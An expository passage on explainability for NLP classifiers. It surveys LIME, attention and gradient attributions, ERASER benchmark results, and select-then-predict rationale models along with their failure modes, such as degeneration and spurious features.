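LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only the model's outputs. It makes many variants of the text by deleting words at random, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula that adds up a weight for every word present. Words with large weights count as important. Suppose the probability of "negative" is 0.95 when a film review contains either of two complaints, sentence 2 or sentence 4, and 0.30 when it contains neither. Deleting one complaint at a time has no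 effect, but LIME also uses variants with both deleted. If the four combinations of the two sentences counted equally, the average probability would be 0.95 with sentence 2 and 0.625 without it. The difference, 0.325, would be the weight of sentence 2, and sentence 4 would get the same weight. In practice LIME gives more influence to variants close to the original. The weights also depend on which variants are sampled, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the resulting uncertainty is large enough to matter.

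### What the first results showed

For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier and applied all three methods to it, along with a random ranking. In the results below, "agreement" is the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Dataset | Method | Agreement (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Movie Reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
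| | Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | Attention | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| | Gradient | 0.232 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| | LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| | Random | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On the film reviews, attention matches human rationales much better than LIME does, but deleting the words LIME ranks highest weakens the prediction more than deleting those attention ranks highest. One would expect this split between plausibility and faithfulness if attention tends to fall on words that look like good reasons. The pattern does not hold on FEVER, where LIME is best on all three scores and attention does no better than chance.

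Agreement and comprehensiveness diverge most on the trial reports. Attention scores 0.506 for agreement, against 0.014 for a random ranking, so it finds much of the text that experts marked. But its comprehensiveness score is −0.002, so deleting the text it finds makes essentially no difference to the classifier's prediction. The classifier performed poorly, with an F1 of 0.429 on the task, and DeYoung and colleagues observe that rankings hardly differ in comprehensiveness when a model performs badly.

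LIME has the highest comprehensiveness score on six of the seven datasets. This is partly because LIME chooses words by deleting text and observing the prediction, which is also how the score is calculated.

The team also tested two select-then-predict models, in which an extractor picks the rationale and a predictor sees only that. For these, they reported only how well the rationales agreed with people's, reasoning that such models are faithful by construction. One model, published in 2016 by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, can learn to select rationales when trained on labels alone. The other was a pipeline of two copies of BERT, a language model from Google. The first copy was trained on human markings to pick sentences, and the second was trained to predict the label from the sentences people had marked.

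| Dataset | Model | Label F1 | Span F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FEVER | Lei, trained without marked rationales | 0.718 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Lei, trained with marked rationales | 0.719 | 0.218 | 0.234 |
| | BERT pipeline, trained with marked rationales | 0.877 | 0.835 | 0.812 |
| Movie Reviews | Lei, trained without marked rationales | 0.920 | 0.012 | 0.322 |
| | Lei, trained with marked rationales | 0.914 | 0.124 | 0.285 |
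| | BERT pipeline, trained with marked rationales | 0.860 | 0.075 | 0.145 |

On FEVER, the model trained without marked rationales selected none of the right text, yet it predicted labels as well as the version trained with marked rationales, perhaps by relying on the wording of the claims. Good predictions therefore don't show that a model's rationales are good. The comparison with the pipeline is not entirely fair, because the team lacked the computing power to run Lei's design with BERT on the larger datasets and used older word representations instead.

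Despite the zero, a model can find evidence without having seen marked examples. *Why do you think that?* (2020) used models that select whole sentences. Without marked rationales, they reached a token F1 of 0.737 on FEVER when selecting one sentence and 0.775 when selecting two. But the one-sentence version averaged only 0.209 on MultiRC, where questions depend on several sentences, and 0.078 on the film reviews.

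On the film reviews, Lei's design trained without marked rationales has the best token F1 and the worst span F1. It can select any words, so it probably picked scattered words from the longer phrases people had highlighted. The pipeline could select only whole sentences, while the original highlights averaged about eight tokens, so it returned a lot of unmarked text.

### The dispute over attention

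When ERASER appeared, researchers were already arguing over whether attention explains anything. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights identify the words responsible for a prediction, they should broadly agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They tested both expectations, mainly on networks that process a text in both directions and adjust each word's representation according to the others.

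Attention agreed only weakly with the other measures. On film reviews, its rank correlation (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation) was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. In a simpler network that represented each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the network mixes information between words before it applies attention.

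Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative review, the largest weight fell on "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time". They found other weights that emphasized "was" and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. In hospital records of patients with diabetes, however, where a few words determine the diagnosis, changing the weights did change the prediction.

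Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights show which vectors matter to the attention layer itself, whatever the encoder had done beforehand. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the rest of the model. On each of four datasets, the decision stayed the same in more than four fifths of cases, even though these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to weigh. They suggest this is partly because several sentences may each be enough to settle the label, as in the film review. So they also removed items in order of importance until the decision changed. In 10 of 16 models with encoders, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for over half of the texts. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer removals than a random order, and they call attention a noisy indicator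 of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the attention weights from the model that computes them and had searched for new weights one text at a time. Finding such weights does not show that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that attention may offer one explanation among several, so finding another does not make it false. Some of the test datasets were also unsuitable, because on news topics a model forced to weight every word equally did almost as well as one with ordinary attention.

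They therefore trained a complete rival model *a* to imitate the predictions of the original model *b* while using different attention. For each text, training minimized

TVD(*ŷ*ₐ, *ŷ*ᵦ) − *λ* · KL(*α*ₐ ‖ *α*ᵦ)

where the first term measures the difference between the two predictions, the second measures the difference between their attention weights, and *λ* sets how much the second matters. This worked, although the alternative weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. On film reviews, the rival kept an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different attention.

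Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with a rival model's weights. So ordinary attention identifies words that are useful for the task, which is good evidence that those words support the label but doesn't establish that the original model relied on them. The success of the rival models counts against that conclusion, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it should concern anyone seeking a single faithful explanation in the weights. In their view, whether attention is explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

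In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone who wants faithful importance scores would start with attention, when gradients, LIME and similar methods were designed to produce them. ERASER's results mostly support their position. Later models have many layers of attention, so a single layer gives an even less complete picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names two methods that have become standard for these models, attention rollout and relevance propagation. Attention rollout averages each layer's table of weights with a table in which every token attends only to itself, then multiplies the results together to trace influence through the whole model. Relevance propagation starts from the output and divides its score among the parts of each earlier layer, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the tokens.

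*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network, ExpNet, to predict whether a person would highlight a token. Its inputs are 24 attention weights for that token from BERT's last layer. Trained on two tasks and tested on a third, ExpNet beat 13 established methods, including LIME and raw attention. On sentences from film reviews, its token F1 was 0.398, while the best other method scored 0.350. Mihaila prefers agreement with people to deletion tests, because deleting words produces unnatural text and a network can compensate for the missing words. Those objections are fair, but agreement with people still measures only plausibility, and a network trained to reproduce human highlights could hide a prejudice like the one in the "Iran" example. Mihaila also trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT had classified correctly, which leaves out the mistakes that a developer would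 most want explained.

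## Models that select text first and predict from it alone

Researchers use attention, gradients and LIME to explain a model that has read the whole text. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) instead used a select-then-predict model, which ERASER later tested. Its extractor outputs a 1 or a 0 for each token, and its predictor sees only the tokens marked 1. The extractor can learn from labels alone because a selection is good if the predictor can get the right answer from it.

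### The loss

Training adjusts both parts to reduce a single number, the loss. Write *z*ₜ for the extractor's output on token *t*, *ŷ* for the prediction from the kept tokens, and *y* for the correct answer. Then

loss = (*ŷ* − *y*)² + *λ*₁ Σₜ *z*ₜ + *λ*₂ Σₜ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|

The first term is the prediction error, squared because the answers in the main experiment were ratings. The second counts the kept tokens. Without it, the extractor could keep everything, making the system an ordinary classifier. The third counts the switches between kept and dropped tokens, so it favours phrases over scattered words. For example, the selections 0 1 1 1 0 0 and 0 1 0 1 0 1 both keep three tokens, but the first has two switches and the second has five. The researcher chooses *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, the weights on the two penalties.

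This loss favours rationales with only enough text to make the prediction. Once the extractor has kept sentence 2 of the film review, adding sentence 4 barely reduces the error but increases the length penalty. Yu and colleagues addressed this in 2019 by adding a second predictor. As Brinner and Zarrieß describe it, this predictor reads only the text the extractor left out, and the extractor learns to make it fail.

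### Beer reviews

Lei and colleagues tested the design on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where people write about a beer and rate its appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. The reviews average 145 words, and only part of each concerns any one aspect. A system that predicts the smell rating should therefore select the words about smell. Earlier researchers had labelled the sentences of 994 reviews by aspect, so the team could check the selections against those labels.

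Beers that smell good usually get good ratings for everything else, so a model could predict the smell rating from comments about the taste. To reduce this problem, for each aspect the team trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less closely related. They left out taste because its ratings remained too closely related to the overall score.

| Method | Appearance: precision (%) | Smell: precision (%) | Palate: precision (%) |
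|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Support vector machine | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Extractor, independent choices | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Extractor, each choice depends on earlier ones | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

Every method selected 13 or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects. With similarly small selections, the predictor's error was close to that of a network that read the full reviews.

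The precision figures are impressive for a system trained without marked rationales, but the test is lenient. A selected word counts as correct anywhere in a sentence about the right aspect, so "the" counts as much as "delicious". The figures show that the extractor found the right topic, but not that the words it selected would justify the rating.

A second experiment suggests that the extractor can miss a better selection. The task was to find similar questions on a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system, scored by mean average precision, which is higher when a system ranks similar questions first. Selections of about 12% of the words scored 54.6%, slightly more than the 53.0% for the whole body of the question. But the title alone, which the extractor could have selected, scored 60.0% with about 10% of the words.

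### Why a yes-or-no choice blocks training

A neural network normally learns from gradients. Training calculates how a tiny change in each number inside the network would affect the loss, then moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose an extractor gives sentence 2 a score of 0.40 and keeps only sentences that score above 0.50. If a tiny change raises the score to 0.41, the extractor still drops the sentence, the predictor receives the same text, and the loss stays the same. The gradient is zero, so it doesn't indicate that keeping the sentence would help. At exactly 0.50, the loss jumps and the gradient is undefined. Wu (2022), in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, surveys the ways around this problem, three of which are common in rationale extraction.

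**REINFORCE.** Lei and colleagues had the extractor output a probability of keeping each token and then choose at random. The average loss over all possible selections changes smoothly with these probabilities, so it has a gradient. Computing that average exactly is hopeless, since a review of 145 words has more than 10⁴³ possible selections. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, estimates the gradient from a few random selections, using the identity

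gradient of the average loss = average of [loss × gradient of log *p*(*z*|*x*)]

where *p*(*z*|*x*) is the probability of selection *z* for text *x*.

The estimates are right on average, but each one is noisy. Suppose the extractor only has to choose whether to keep sentence 2, and it keeps it with probability *p* = 0.5. The loss is 0.1 if it keeps the sentence and 0.9 if it doesn't. The average loss is 0.1*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*), so the true gradient is −0.8, and raising *p* lowers the loss. The estimate from one random choice is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if the extractor keeps the sentence and −0.9/0.5 = −1.8 if it doesn't. These average to −0.8, but both are far from it, and the first has the wrong sign. In a real review, the extractor makes about 145 choices at once and gets one loss for all of them, so the noise is much worse.

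One remedy is to subtract a typical loss before multiplying. Subtracting 0.5 in this example makes both estimates −0.8. The estimates still differ in real cases, and Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues still found REINFORCE unstable in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020).

**A stretched distribution.** Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, separated the randomness from the numbers that the extractor learns. For each token, the extractor outputs two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. The system draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and computes

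*k* = (1 − (1 − *u*)^(1/*b*))^(1/*a*)

*t* = −0.1 + 1.2*k*

*z* = min(1, max(0, *t*))

The first line gives a value between 0 and 1 that follows the Kumaraswamy distribution. The second stretches the range to between −0.1 and 1.1, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With *a* = *b* = 0.5, draws of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give *z* = 0, 0.575 and 1, and about 16% of all draws give exactly 0 and 21% exactly 1. For the draws in between, *z* changes smoothly with *a* and *b*, so ordinary gradients reach the extractor. Bastings and colleagues call the result HardKuma.

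The probability that *z* is 0 also has an exact formula, so the expected number of kept tokens has a gradient too. This lets the researcher specify a share of text to keep, and training adjusts the penalty until the expected share matches it. In the 2016 design, researchers had to find the right *λ*₁ by trial and error.

When selecting the same shares of the beer reviews, HardKuma raised precision to 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. Bastings and colleagues also tested it on single sentences from film reviews, with five labels from very negative to very positive. Keeping about 40% of the text, HardKuma got 45.8% of the labels right, compared with 42.2% for the REINFORCE version and 47.4% for a model that used the full text.

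The drawback is that some values can remain fractional after training. The predictor then receives a word's vector multiplied by, say, 0.4, but a plain highlight would show that word as fully selected.

**Gumbel-softmax.** Here the extractor gives each token two scores, *s*₁ for keeping it and *s*₀ for dropping it. The system adds random noise *g* to each score and computes

*z* = exp((*s*₁ + *g*₁)/*τ*) / [exp((*s*₁ + *g*₁)/*τ*) + exp((*s*₀ + *g*₀)/*τ*)]

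The temperature *τ* controls how close *z* is to 0 or 1. If the noisy scores are 1.2 for keeping a token and 0.7 for dropping it, *z* is 0.52 at a temperature of 5, which leaves the token about half kept, and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the temperature therefore brings each choice closer to yes or no, but makes the gradients noisier.

In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) therefore lower the temperature from 5 to 0.1 during training. They also round *z* to 0 or 1 before passing the text to the predictor, so it receives each token either whole or not at all. They calculate gradients as if they had not rounded *z*. The resulting gradient is not the true one, but Wu reports that this trick works well in practice.

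The extractor learns from the predictor which selections are useful, but the predictor can learn only from what the extractor selects. Dai and Goebel call this the "chicken and egg" problem, and better gradients don't remove it. They address it in small models by training them to imitate the selections and predictions of a larger one.

### Setting the share of text to keep

Paranjape and colleagues replaced the length penalty with one derived from the information bottleneck, a principle from information theory. Write *X* for the text, *Z* for the rationale and *Y* for the label. The mutual information *I* of two quantities measures how much one reveals about the other. The goal is to minimize

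*I*(*X*, *Z*) − *β* · *I*(*Z*, *Y*)

so that the rationale reveals little about the text as a whole but a lot about the label. These quantities are hard to compute for real text, so the team minimized a substitute:

average of [−log *q*(*y* | kept sentences)] + *β* Σⱼ KL(*p*ⱼ ‖ *π*)

Here *q* is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label, *p*ⱼ is the probability that the extractor keeps sentence *j*, and *β* now weights the second term. The prior *π* is the share of sentences that the researcher expects a rationale to contain. The KL divergence measures how far *p*ⱼ is from *π*:

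KL(*p* ‖ *π*) = *p* log(*p*/*π*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *π*))

If *π* is 0.2, the penalty for a sentence is 0 when *p* is 0.2, 1.61 when the extractor is certain to keep it, and 0.22 when it is certain to drop it. Because the penalty is larger for keeping a sentence, the sentence has to improve the prediction enough to offset it. In the 2016 design, by contrast, the penalty falls with every token dropped and is lowest when no text is selected.

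Paranjape and colleagues point out that the KL term alone doesn't guarantee a short rationale. If an extractor keeps every sentence of every text, its choices reveal nothing about the text, but the predictor still receives all of it. They prevent this by keeping *π* below 0.5, and they set its value either from the share of text that people marked or by tuning.

This controlled the length well. With a target of 20% on BoolQ, the extractor kept 22% of sentences on average, while a competing method whose length penalty switches off at the target kept only 4%. With a target of 25% on MultiRC, they kept 26% and 11%. *TEFM* (2026) has since applied the idea beyond text, combining a prediction term with a sparse prior to select features from structured data.

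To compare predictions, the team kept the highest-ranked sentences up to the target share. The scores below are F1 on the labels. The last column is for a model that used only human rationales in both training and prediction.

| Dataset | Share kept | Full text | Length penalty | Information bottleneck | Human rationales |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FEVER | 20% | 89.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 91.8 |
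| MultiRC | 25% | 66.8 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 76.6 |
| Movie Reviews | 40% | 91.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 97.0 |
| BoolQ | 20% | 65.6 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 52.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 71.7 |

The information bottleneck beats the length penalty in every comparison, but by less than three points. Judging by the last column, predicting from a small part of the text doesn't seem to reduce accuracy if it is the right part, so the extractors lose accuracy mainly because they select the wrong text. Some of the advantage of human-selected text may be spurious, because annotators mark text in support of an answer and their selection can itself reveal that answer.

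These models score much better when some of their training examples include human rationales. When Paranjape and colleagues added human rationales for a quarter of the training examples, the scores rose to 88.8 on FEVER and 66.4 on MultiRC, almost as high as with the full text.

### FRESH: three separate steps

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoided the training problem by never training the extractor and predictor together. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

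1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts, and use attention, gradients or a similar method to score each token's importance.
2. Turn the scores into rationales, either by keeping the highest-scoring tokens or by keeping the unbroken span with the highest total. A separate extractor can also learn to reproduce these selections.
3. Train a new classifier that sees only the rationales.

The first classifier only scores tokens, and the second makes the predictions, so the method doesn't require attention to faithfully explain the first classifier. Poor scores will make the second classifier less accurate, but the rationale will still be the only part of the document it receives.

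Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with the two earlier designs, rebuilding all of them with BERT. The table gives the F1 score of each design's best variant. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, here labelled only positive or negative, and AGNews contains news articles on four topics.

| Dataset | Share kept | Full text | 2016 design | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
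| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| AGNews | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

FRESH comes close to the full-text model on three of the five datasets, and its scores varied much less between training runs than those of the 2016 design. On SST, the 2016 design scored from 0.47 to 0.84 depending only on the random seed used in training, while FRESH with attention stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

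The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the two older designs. Both tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues forced the selections to the set length during testing. The older models' predictors had not necessarily learned from selections of that length.

The team also asked people to work out the label from the rationale alone, using 100 examples from each of two datasets. With unbroken spans from FRESH, people labelled 92% of the film reviews correctly, compared with 84% for random spans and 99% for human rationales. On MultiRC, they were right 69% of the time with FRESH's spans, 65% with random spans and 87% with human rationales. FRESH's spans were therefore only a little more useful to people than random ones, even where the second classifier did nearly as well as a full-text model.

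### One sentence at a time

*Why do you think that?* avoids yes-or-no choices during training altogether. It splits a document into sentences, pairs each with the claim or question, and has a single BERT model predict the label from each pair separately. Sentence *i* gets a loss *l*ᵢ, which is low if the prediction from it is right, and a confidence *c*ᵢ, the model's score for the label it favours. Training minimizes

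Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = exp(*c*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*c*ⱼ/*τ*)

The weights add up to 1, so the model can't reduce the loss by assigning low confidence to every sentence. It has to assign higher confidence to the sentences that lead to the right label. If two sentences have losses of 0.1 and 0.7, equal weights give a total of 0.40, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.16. After training, the sentence with the highest confidence is the rationale, and the model's prediction from it is the output.

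On FEVER, this method reached an overlap F1 of 75.6 under ERASER's span-matching rule, without training on marked rationales. The 2016 design scored 0 on the same measure. The method predicted 90.1% of the labels correctly, compared with 90.2% for BERT given the whole document. FEVER suits the method well because a single sentence is usually enough to judge the claim, and the annotators marked whole sentences.

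The method works badly on film reviews, where it got only 60.6% of the labels right, compared with 90.1% for ordinary BERT, because reviews usually contain both praise and criticism. In our negative review, the model would have to predict "negative" from "The lighting is lovely" or learn to be unsure about it. The first would make it mislabel positive reviews, and the second would make it ignore useful praise. The method was also unreliable on MultiRC, where in one of three training runs the model never selected a sentence that people had marked.

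### Are these models faithful by construction?

Jain and colleagues describe FRESH as faithful by construction because its predictor receives only the rationale. The claim is still common. Dai and Goebel say the select-then-predict design guarantees faithfulness, and *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) says it ensures that the selected words "were responsible for the classification".

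The predictor reads only the rationale, so changing a word outside it cannot change the prediction if the selection stays the same. But the extractor reads the whole text, so changing an unselected word can change the selection, and through it the prediction. The rationale therefore does not include everything that affected the output.

Suppose an extractor has learned that reviewers who mention a friend tend to dislike the film. It finds "friend" in sentence 3 of our review and passes on sentence 2, "The plot makes no sense." The predictor correctly outputs "negative". If the review had said "sister" instead, the extractor would have passed on "The lighting is lovely" and the output would have been "positive". The word "friend" determined the result but doesn't appear in the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. The loss doesn't penalize it, since sentence 2 is short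 and leads to the right label.

The predictor might also ignore the meaning of the words it receives. An extractor could work out the label itself and signal it by position, for example by selecting text near the start for "positive" and near the end for "negative". Jacovi and Goldberg call such hidden signals Trojan explanations. To look for them, they trained a separate network to guess a model's decisions from the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without any of the words. These are the percentages it guessed correctly:

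| Dataset | Chance | 2016 design | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AGNews | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |

The positions carry information about the decision, especially in the two designs that train the extractor and predictor together. As Jacovi and Goldberg say, this doesn't prove that the predictor uses it. The positions may differ only because useful words occur in different places in positive and negative reviews. But nothing in the design rules out a hidden signal, and a reader looking at the highlighted words would be unlikely to notice one.

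In fact checking and question answering, the predictor also reads the claim or question, which the extractor never removes. The model in *Why do you think that?* could predict from the claim alone but rarely did, so it nearly always displayed a sentence as its rationale. On 717 FEVER examples in which the claim's wording doesn't give away the label, its F1 was 65.1, down from 90.1 on the normal test set and about the same as ordinary BERT's 64.5. This suggests that the claim's wording had influenced many of its predictions on the normal test set, whatever sentence it displayed.

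The same model does avoid the dominant selector. It scores each sentence without seeing the others, so "friend" in sentence 3 can't make it more confident about sentence 2. It chooses a sentence because it is more confident about that sentence than any other. For the same reason, it can't use context, such as an earlier sentence that identifies who "he" is. It also can't show which words within the sentence mattered.

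Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH doesn't readily show why it selected a particular rationale, and that they don't clearly understand how the predictor uses that rationale. Even so, separating the extractor from the predictor helps with finding errors because, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, a developer can see whether the extractor chose the wrong text or the predictor drew the wrong conclusion from the right text.

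Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order when explaining decisions to users. The model first predicts from the full text, a selector then picks a highlight, and a final check confirms that the model makes the same prediction from the highlight alone. This does not affect the model's accuracy, and it presents the highlight as evidence for a decision the model has already made. But unlike select-then-predict models, this method cannot guarantee that the original prediction relied only on the highlight, because the predictor has read the full text.

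## How select-then-predict models end up with wrong rationales

Training a select-then-predict model usually rewards the extractor whenever the predictor gets the label right. The reward doesn't depend on whether the selected text supports the label, so the extractor can get the same reward for selecting text that doesn't.

### Private codes

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) describe an extreme kind of hidden signal that they call degeneration. The extractor keeps only a comma if the review is negative and only a full stop if it is positive. A predictor that learns this code can be right every time. The loss is then very low, because the predictions are correct and the rationale is as short as possible, but the reader sees only a punctuation mark.

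Yu and colleagues found signs of this when they trained the 2016 design of Lei and colleagues on passages about the appearance of beers. One favourable passage mentions a dark-brown colour, a huge tan head and thick lacing (the foam left on the glass). The extractor selected the colour. It tended to select colour words, which come first in most of these passages, and Yu and colleagues infer that it used some colours to signal "positive" and others to signal "negative". This is plausible but not certain, since some colours may really make a beer look better. The model also did worse on new passages than a classifier that read the full text, getting 76.4% of labels right compared with 82.3%.

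Yu and colleagues thought that extractors also struggle because they have to find evidence for a label they haven't been given. In their introspective extractor, an ordinary classifier first predicts the label from the full text, and the extractor then receives the text and that label. This improves accuracy but makes degeneration worse, because the extractor only has to pass the label on.

To prevent this, they added the complement predictor mentioned in the previous section, which tries to predict the label from the text left out of the rationale. The extractor's loss gains the term

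max(0, *L*ₚ − *L*𝒸 + *h*)

where *L*ₚ is the predictor's loss on the rationale, *L*𝒸 is the complement predictor's loss, and *h* is the required gap between them. Take *h* = 0.5. If the extractor keeps only a full stop from our film review, both complaints stay in the complement. Both losses might then be 0.1, which makes the extra term 0.5. If it keeps both complaints instead, *L*𝒸 might rise to 0.7, and the extra term falls to zero.

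The table shows results on the beer passages, with about eight words selected from each. A classifier that read the full text got 87.1% of labels right.

| Design | Correct labels from the rationale (%) | Correct labels from the complement (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2016 design | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| 2016 design with complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Introspective extractor | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Introspective extractor with complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 |

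Without the complement predictor, the introspective extractor almost matches the full-text classifier while leaving nearly all the useful text in the complement. In a separate test on whole beer reviews, 68% of the words it selected were in the passages people had marked. With the complement predictor, this rose to 86%, about the same as the 2016 design. The complement still contained useful text, and predictions from it were right 73.6% of the time.

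Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, object that a complement predictor puts the missing evidence into the rationale but doesn't keep noise out. A rationale could therefore contain both complaints and a comma that the predictor reads as a code. They also found that a predictor can do well on rationales but fail on the full reviews, which contain more information. This suggests that it has learned something other than what the words mean. They therefore train another predictor on full reviews, freeze it, and use it to check the rationales, since it never learned to read a comma as a code. On reviews of beers and hotels, this raised overlap with human markings by up to 8.6% over the best earlier method.

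### The maximum mutual information criterion

Even without a private code, an extractor can select text that predicts the label but doesn't justify it. The standard training objective allows this. It is known as the maximum mutual information criterion, and it chooses the rationale *Z* that reveals the most about the label *Y*, within limits on length and on the number of separate pieces:

maximize *I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*Z*)

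*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing any text, which depends only on the dataset. *H*(*Y*|*Z*) is the average uncertainty left after seeing the rationale. The usual classification loss is the average of −log of the probability given to the correct label, and the lowest loss any predictor could reach from the rationale is *H*(*Y*|*Z*). Training the extractor to reduce this lowest loss therefore amounts to maximizing mutual information.

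*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows the problem with beer reviews labelled with the rating for smell. Only the passage about smell justifies that rating. But because a beer's ratings are closely related, the passages about smell, taste and the overall verdict each predict it correctly 90% of the time in the paper's numerical example. If the two labels are equally common, *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit and each passage leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so each has 0.53 bits of mutual information with the label. The criterion therefore does not favour the passage about smell over the other two.

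The passage that justifies the label is often more informative than the others, but an extractor can still settle on the wrong one. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a label for a beer's appearance. Reputable brands tend to make beers that both look and taste good, so comments on taste also help predict this label. Comments on appearance predict it 90% of the time in the example, and comments on taste 75.6% of the time. The mutual information with the label is 0.53 bits for appearance, 0.20 for taste and zero for irrelevant text. An extractor that starts with irrelevant text can therefore improve by moving to the comments on taste, and it may get stuck there.

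Text that predicts the label without justifying it is called a spurious feature. Whether selecting it is a mistake depends on what the rationale is for. Dai and Goebel give the example of a model that learns from biased training data to predict cancer from the name of the hospital in a radiology report. They defend the hospital name as a rationale, since it reflects what the model learned and warns the reader not to trust the diagnosis. Chang and colleagues also accept that spurious rationales may describe the model's behaviour faithfully. But a doctor looking for evidence of cancer in the report needs a rationale that contains the symptoms.

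### Looking for relationships that stay the same

Chang and colleagues' remedy requires training data divided into groups, which they call environments. For beer reviews, these might be brands. They require the rationale to satisfy

*Y* ⊥ *E* | *Z*

which means that once the rationale is known, the environment *E* gives no further information about the label.

In their numerical example, half the reviews in the first environment praise the smell, compared with 60% in the second. A review that praises the smell has a 90% chance of a positive smell rating in both environments. But a review with a favourable overall verdict has a 90% chance of a positive smell rating in the first environment and a 92.6% chance in the second, because positive ratings are more common there. This small difference is enough to show that the overall verdict is a spurious feature.

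The method trains two predictors on the rationale and gives only one of them the environment each review comes from. It penalises the extractor if that predictor does better than the other.

One test of the method inserted a comma or full stop at the start of each sentence in film reviews. The punctuation matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% or 30% of the time in the test reviews. The 2016 design selected the inserted punctuation in 78% of test reviews and got 72.3% of labels right, while the new method never selected it and got 87.1% right. A complement predictor would be counterproductive here, because the extractor would have to put all the inserted punctuation into the rationale to keep it from revealing the label to that predictor.

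Chang and colleagues took real beer reviews with closely related ratings and grouped them by how strong that relationship was. When each method selected 20 words for appearance, overlap with human markings (F1) was 53.5 for their method, 12.3 for the 2016 design and 14.5 for the version with a complement predictor. Accuracies on reviews held back from training were much closer, at 81.3%, 77.7% and 82.6%, so the version with a complement predictor was the most accurate even though its rationales were mostly about the wrong thing.

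The method depends on finding suitable environments. In the 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues object that this requires prior knowledge of the spurious features, and that no practical division of the data is likely to expose all of these features.

Another approach changes the training data. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) builds on earlier work that adds altered copies of the training texts. For example, one could turn praise for a beer's smell into criticism, switch the smell label to negative, and leave the comments on taste alone. If every review had such a copy, the comments on taste would appear equally often with each smell label and would no longer help predict it. But a person or program must first find the passage to rewrite, which is the original problem of finding the rationale.

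### Scoring a selection by what remains

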